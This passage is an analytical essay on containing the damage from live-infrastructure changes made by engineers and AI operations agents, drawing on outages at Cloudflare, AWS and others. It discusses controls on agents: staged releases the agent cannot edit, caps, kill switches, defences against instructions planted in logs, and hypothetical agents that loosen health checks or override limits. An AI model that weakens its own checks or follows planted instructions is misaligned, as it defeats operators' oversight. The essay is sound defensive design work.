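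A rule based on the count of 38 would send both the shorter time to live and the wrong address to a person for approval. To treat them differently, a rule has to check the new value, for instance by accepting only addresses on a list of the company's database servers. This check would catch the mistyped digit, but not a valid setting that triggers an unknown defect, as happened at Cloudflare in December 2025.

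## Limits on how far and how fast a change spreads

A company can limit the damage from a change without knowing what depends on the system being changed. It can restrict how many machines act on the change at first, how fast the change proceeds, and how much shared capacity it may remove. These limits also reduce the damage from unknown defects, which a dependency map can't show.

The most detailed account of putting these controls in place covers Code Orange: Fail Small, the safety programme that Cloudflare (2026) declared finished on 1 May 2026.

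### Separating the proposal from the release

An agent with permission to edit a live setting usually also controls when every machine receives the new value. A company can separate these two powers by having the agent write its change to a queue, so the agent needs no permission to change the live machines. A release system with its own credentials then copies the change to a few machines, checks their health, and widens the release.

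Snapstone is Cloudflare's system for releasing configuration changes. It packages each change, releases it gradually and reverses it if health checks fail. Teams choose which configuration it handles, such as a data file or a flag that turns a feature off. Teams could release changes gradually before Snapstone, but each had to do a lot of work to set this up, and they did it inconsistently.

Suppose a release goes to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them, and the check at each stage has an 80% chance of catching a given fault. The average share of machines that the fault reaches is

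0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100% = 6.4%.

Without stages, it would be 100%. But the calculation assumes that each check is a new chance to catch the fault, which isn't true if the fault appears only after the release has finished.

The stages also have to divide up the machines that read the change, which Cloudflare's staged database grant failed to do in November 2025. Cloudflare now runs separate copies of Workers, its service for running customers' code, for different groups of customers, and releases new versions to free customers first. In one week in April 2026 it started more than 50 of these releases, often with several under way at once, so staged releases can still be frequent. This order means that free customers bear most of the risk of a bad release, while the most critical customers wait longest for fixes.

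An agent that can propose changes shouldn't also be able to edit the health checks or the release plan. If someone asked it to get a stuck release moving, it might raise the permitted error rate.

### Caps on breadth and rate

In February 2026, Cloudflare's clean-up task withdrew about 1,100 customer prefixes in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute. At that rate, a limit of 1% of the 4,306 prefixes would have stopped the task after about 43 withdrawals, or two minutes, which is 15 minutes before engineers began investigating. A 10% limit would have stopped it after about 20 minutes, half an hour before the engineers did.

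A cap on rate alone would have been less effective than a cap on the total. At five withdrawals a minute, the task would still have removed 250 prefixes in the 50 minutes that people took to find and stop it. A cap on the total works even if nobody notices the problem. However, it will also interrupt some legitimate work, for example when a customer with 50 prefixes leaves the service, and someone then has to approve the remaining withdrawals.

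After that outage, Cloudflare promised a circuit breaker and staged snapshots, which would put the cap between the database and the network. Tuber and Trumic add that failures in customers' services could also trip the breaker. The design should help even if a program deletes every prefix with one command, because the network can keep using the previous snapshot. But customers can't directly update their own addresses while the breaker is holding back new snapshots.

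Limiting the number of writes doesn't work for every class of action. Google's June 2025 outage began with one policy change, so a limit of 43 changes would not have prevented it. For such changes, the cap has to limit how many machines receive the new value, which makes it a form of staged rollout. Agents also need to share a cap, because ten agents with a separate limit of 43 withdrawals each could together remove 430 prefixes.

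Podala Narasimha proposes another circuit breaker, which stops the agent and alerts a person after several failed repairs to the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. An agent that kept restarting a program because of a fault in the program's database would soon trip it. The paper reports no measurements, and the breaker could count a temporary recovery as a successful repair in an outage like Cloudflare's in November 2025, when the network repeatedly recovered by itself for a few minutes at a time.

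### A floor under shared capacity

On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer removed too many servers from S3, the company's storage service, in us-east-1. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the team was investigating a slow billing system. The engineer had the necessary permission and was following an established procedure. At 9:37 AM Pacific time, the engineer ran a command to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly.

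The command removed a larger set of servers, which supported two other parts of S3. One tracks where every object in the region is stored, and the other finds space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS hadn't fully restarted either in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. S3 didn't return to normal until 1:54 PM. The outage also affected Lambda and launches of new EC2 servers.

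Afterwards, AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. If subsystem *i* has *n*ᵢ servers, needs at least *m*ᵢ, and would lose *r*ᵢ, the rule is

*n*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢ for every *i*.

The rule doesn't require anyone to know which services depend on S3. The tool only has to know which subsystems each server supports.

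When several agents can remove servers, the tool must also check the floor and reserve the servers in a single step. Suppose a subsystem has 12 servers and a floor of 10, and two agents each ask to remove two. If the tool checks both requests before it removes anything, both pass and only eight servers remain.

A capacity floor costs money, because the company has to own spare servers, and it can delay maintenance when capacity is short. It also depends on a correct estimate of what each server can handle, which Microsoft didn't have for its email gateway in November 2026. AWS expected its new checks to prevent a similar mistake from causing another outage, which seems right for the tool it changed. AWS said it was auditing its other tools for the same weakness.

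### Rejecting bad input and keeping the last good copy

Programs can protect themselves from a bad change by not loading it. Under Code Orange, Cloudflare's teams reviewed what each important product does when it receives data it can't use. The product should keep its old configuration if possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no old copy, it should either keep running with fewer functions or stop, whichever does less harm. Bot detection now keeps running, so visitors would still reach customers' sites, though a login service would presumably still have to stop.

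Old copies of DNS records can limit the effect of a bad change. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, published broken DNSSEC signatures, which resolvers use to check that DNS answers are genuine. Millions of domains became unreachable. Cloudflare reports that its resolver reduced the effect by serving expired answers. Resolvers had grounds to reject DENIC's new data because they can detect a broken signature, but they had no such grounds to reject DynamoDB's empty record.

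Keeping an old copy can weaken security. Someone whose access a company has just revoked still has it on every machine using the old permission data. The old copy can also contain the fault, as Azure Front Door's did in October 2025. Microsoft's pre-loading check, Food Taster, reduces this risk.

Cloudflare has also turned its lessons into coding rules, and it uses AI reviewers to flag code that breaks them. It says the rules would have stopped the code behind both 2025 outages before release. That is probably true, but two of the rules closely match the bugs that caused those outages, so it is weak evidence that the rules would catch unknown bugs. In February 2026, the faulty clean-up code passed review and was in the code base for almost 15 days before release.

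### Repair tools outside the failure

For the first two hours of the S3 outage, AWS couldn't update the individual entries on its status page because the page's administration tool depended on S3. AWS posted updates on Twitter instead, and later changed the tool to run across several regions.

Cloudflare had a more serious version of this problem because it protects its internal tools with its own security products. Only a few people could use the emergency access, and it gave them few tools. Code Orange added backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April 2026. Each backup route also makes a company somewhat less secure, because an attacker could use it too.

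An operations agent's model, its logs and the backups of any data it can change should also be kept separate, so that they survive a mistake by the agent. Jarmak notes that a warning in an agent's prompt doesn't remove any of its capabilities. Backup credentials should therefore be stored where the agent can't read them, unlike the token that an agent found on a PocketOS machine.

People also need a way to stop the agent. Podala Narasimha recommends one rehearsed action that revokes its credentials, shuts down its program, isolates it from the network and ends its sessions at the gateway that relays its commands. Several of these steps go through the Kubernetes API servers, so an overload like OpenAI's could block them. Ending the sessions might still work, and a drill with the API servers switched off would test this.

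### What human approval adds

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. In Podala Narasimha's version, the person sees who asked for the action and why, the exact command and a preview of the result. The approval covers only that command and expires.

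Having a person approve a preview of the action works well when the preview shows the mistake. Most people would refuse a routine clean-up that listed 4,306 prefixes, or a website change that deleted an unrelated course database. But the preview lists only what the action writes, W(a), not the systems that depend on those resources. Before Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, an approver would have seen only that engineers were turning off an internal testing tool. Reviewers missed the danger in the change that took Cloudflare's public DNS resolver offline in July 2025.

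Approval also takes a lot of time. If one change in 10,000 triggers an unknown defect, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who takes two minutes per approval would spend about 333 hours reviewing changes for every harmful one, and might well approve it anyway. Huang and Zhou warn that people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex.

Fewer requests with better information would help. Each could show how many services depend on the resource, how much spare capacity is left, and whether the repair tools would survive a failure. The reviewer's decision also has to determine whether the action goes ahead. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which the agent can still carry out an action after a reviewer rejects it.

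### Has Code Orange worked?

Cloudflare says the finished Code Orange programme would have prevented the November and December 2025 outages. But Hochstein points out that the programme contributed to the February 2026 outage. Engineers automated the removal of prefixes while colleagues were still building staged testing and better correctness checks for the same database. A company could make the same mistake by giving an agent a manual job before the limits on that job are ready.

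Cloudflare's record since May 2026 is encouraging. Its list of outage reports includes six about failures of its own services between 12 June 2025 and 20 February 2026. At that rate, there would have been about four more between 1 May and late October 2026, but the list has none. However, Cloudflare chooses which incidents to write about, and six is a small number to base a rate on.

Smaller failures have continued. IsDown's *Cloudflare is investigating issues with network performance in ENAM and WNAM, US* (2026) records about ten hours of poor performance across much of North America on 1 July, without giving a cause. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) counts between 78 and 101 incidents a month from April to October, and the most recent were mostly minor and confined to one region or product. We would expect this pattern from a network that keeps failures small, but Pingoru only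 began tracking Cloudflare in April, so there are no earlier figures to compare. A count of the harmful changes that Snapstone has stopped would be better evidence.

### The case against these limits

Security teams have good reasons to want speed. Let *a* be the share of customers under attack, *T* the extra minutes that a staged release takes, *p* the chance that the fix breaks the network, and *L* the length of the resulting outage. If staging would catch the fault, and an attack is as bad as an outage, releasing at once is better when

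*pL* < *aT*.

With 1% of customers under attack, a ten-minute delay and a 25-minute outage, the break-even value of *p* is 0.4%. An immediate release makes sense for a well-tested type of rule that causes outages less often than that, but it's harder to defend for a hurried change to a part of the system that engineers rarely touch. A company could therefore keep a fast route for a few types of security change and let only people, not agents, use it. Turning off Cloudflare's testing tool in December 2025 wouldn't have qualified for that route.

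Limits can also slow or block recovery. If Cloudflare had allowed only 43 route changes an hour in either direction, restoring 1,100 prefixes would have taken more than 25 hours. OpenAI's engineers shrank their clusters in 2024 to relieve the control plane, and a strict capacity floor might have stopped them. One answer is to set a higher cap for returning to a recorded earlier state and to let an engineer lift any limit for a short time. The engineer should still restore resources in batches to avoid a second overload. An agent shouldn't have the same override because it could mistake an ordinary problem for an emergency.

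A third objection is that restrictions make agents worse at their job. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that tighter containment reduces what an agent can do. For example, an agent that can read only its own team's measurements can't see that its change has harmed another team. One reply is to give agents wide read access but narrow write access, and to cap the load their reads may cause.

Wide read access is also risky, because an attacker can plant instructions in a log or ticket that the agent reads. Podala Narasimha suggests using two agents. One reads the raw text but cannot change anything, and the other plans changes from the first agent's structured summaries. This reduces the risk, but a summary may leave out the detail that would have shown the harm.

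### A permission policy for an operations agent

The policy below is for an agent working on live systems and draws on the outages and proposals. Nobody has tested it as a whole. "Propose only" means the agent submits a change, a person approves it, and a separate system releases it. "Forbid" means only a person may start the action.

| Action | Treatment | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Allow with limits | one load cap for all agents, no access to passwords or keys | OpenAI, 2024, for the load cap |
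| Restart a server that nothing else uses | Allow | none | inference |
| Shorten a DNS record's time to live | Allow with limits | one record at a time, never below 30 seconds | inference |
| Change the address in a DNS record | Propose only | address on an approved list, tried by one service first | AWS, October 2025 |
| Withdraw an internet route | Forbid | a cap also applies to people | Cloudflare, February 2026; Facebook, 2021 |
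| Change a setting that software copies to many regions | Propose only | staged by the machines that read it | Google, June 2025; Cloudflare, December 2025 |
| Grant or remove access | Propose only | regular queries compared on one changed machine first | Cloudflare, November 2025; Microsoft, February 2026 |
| Edit the company's own settings at a shared provider | Allow with limits | one change at a time, with older versions saved | Azure Front Door, 2025; Fastly, 2021 |
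| Restart a cache server | Allow with limits | one at a time across all agents, if the database can take the load | Slack, 2022, and experiments |
| Remove shared servers, or move traffic onto them | Allow with limits | a floor set for the next daily peak | AWS, 2017; Microsoft, November 2026 |
| Install software on every node | Propose only | load measured at two cluster sizes | OpenAI, 2024 |
| Delete stored data or backups | Forbid | none | PocketOS and the course platform, 2026 |
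| Change its own limits, or use emergency access | Forbid | none | inference |

Ten of the 13 entries are based on real incidents, which show that the action can do serious harm. The evidence that the treatments work is weaker. The February 2026 figures support a cap on route withdrawals, and Microsoft's test of Food Taster supports trying a configuration before customers depend on it. AWS adopted a capacity floor after an outage that such a floor would probably have prevented. The specific numbers, such as 30 seconds, are judgements.

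Podala Narasimha's scheme is stricter in places, requiring approval for every direct change to a live system, including a cache restart. The policy above allows some of these changes without approval because a tool can check the load faster and more reliably than a person. The entry for settings at a shared provider protects the agent's own company but does little for the provider's other customers, who depend on the provider's safeguards.

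The company can relax the policy as it gains experience. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and not counting success in one class as evidence for another. Even within one class, the company needs a long record to show that failures are rare. After *n* independent changes without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free changes, or 600 days at 50 a day. The company could drop the approval step sooner if it keeps the staged release, because a failure that the health checks catch would still reach only a few machines.
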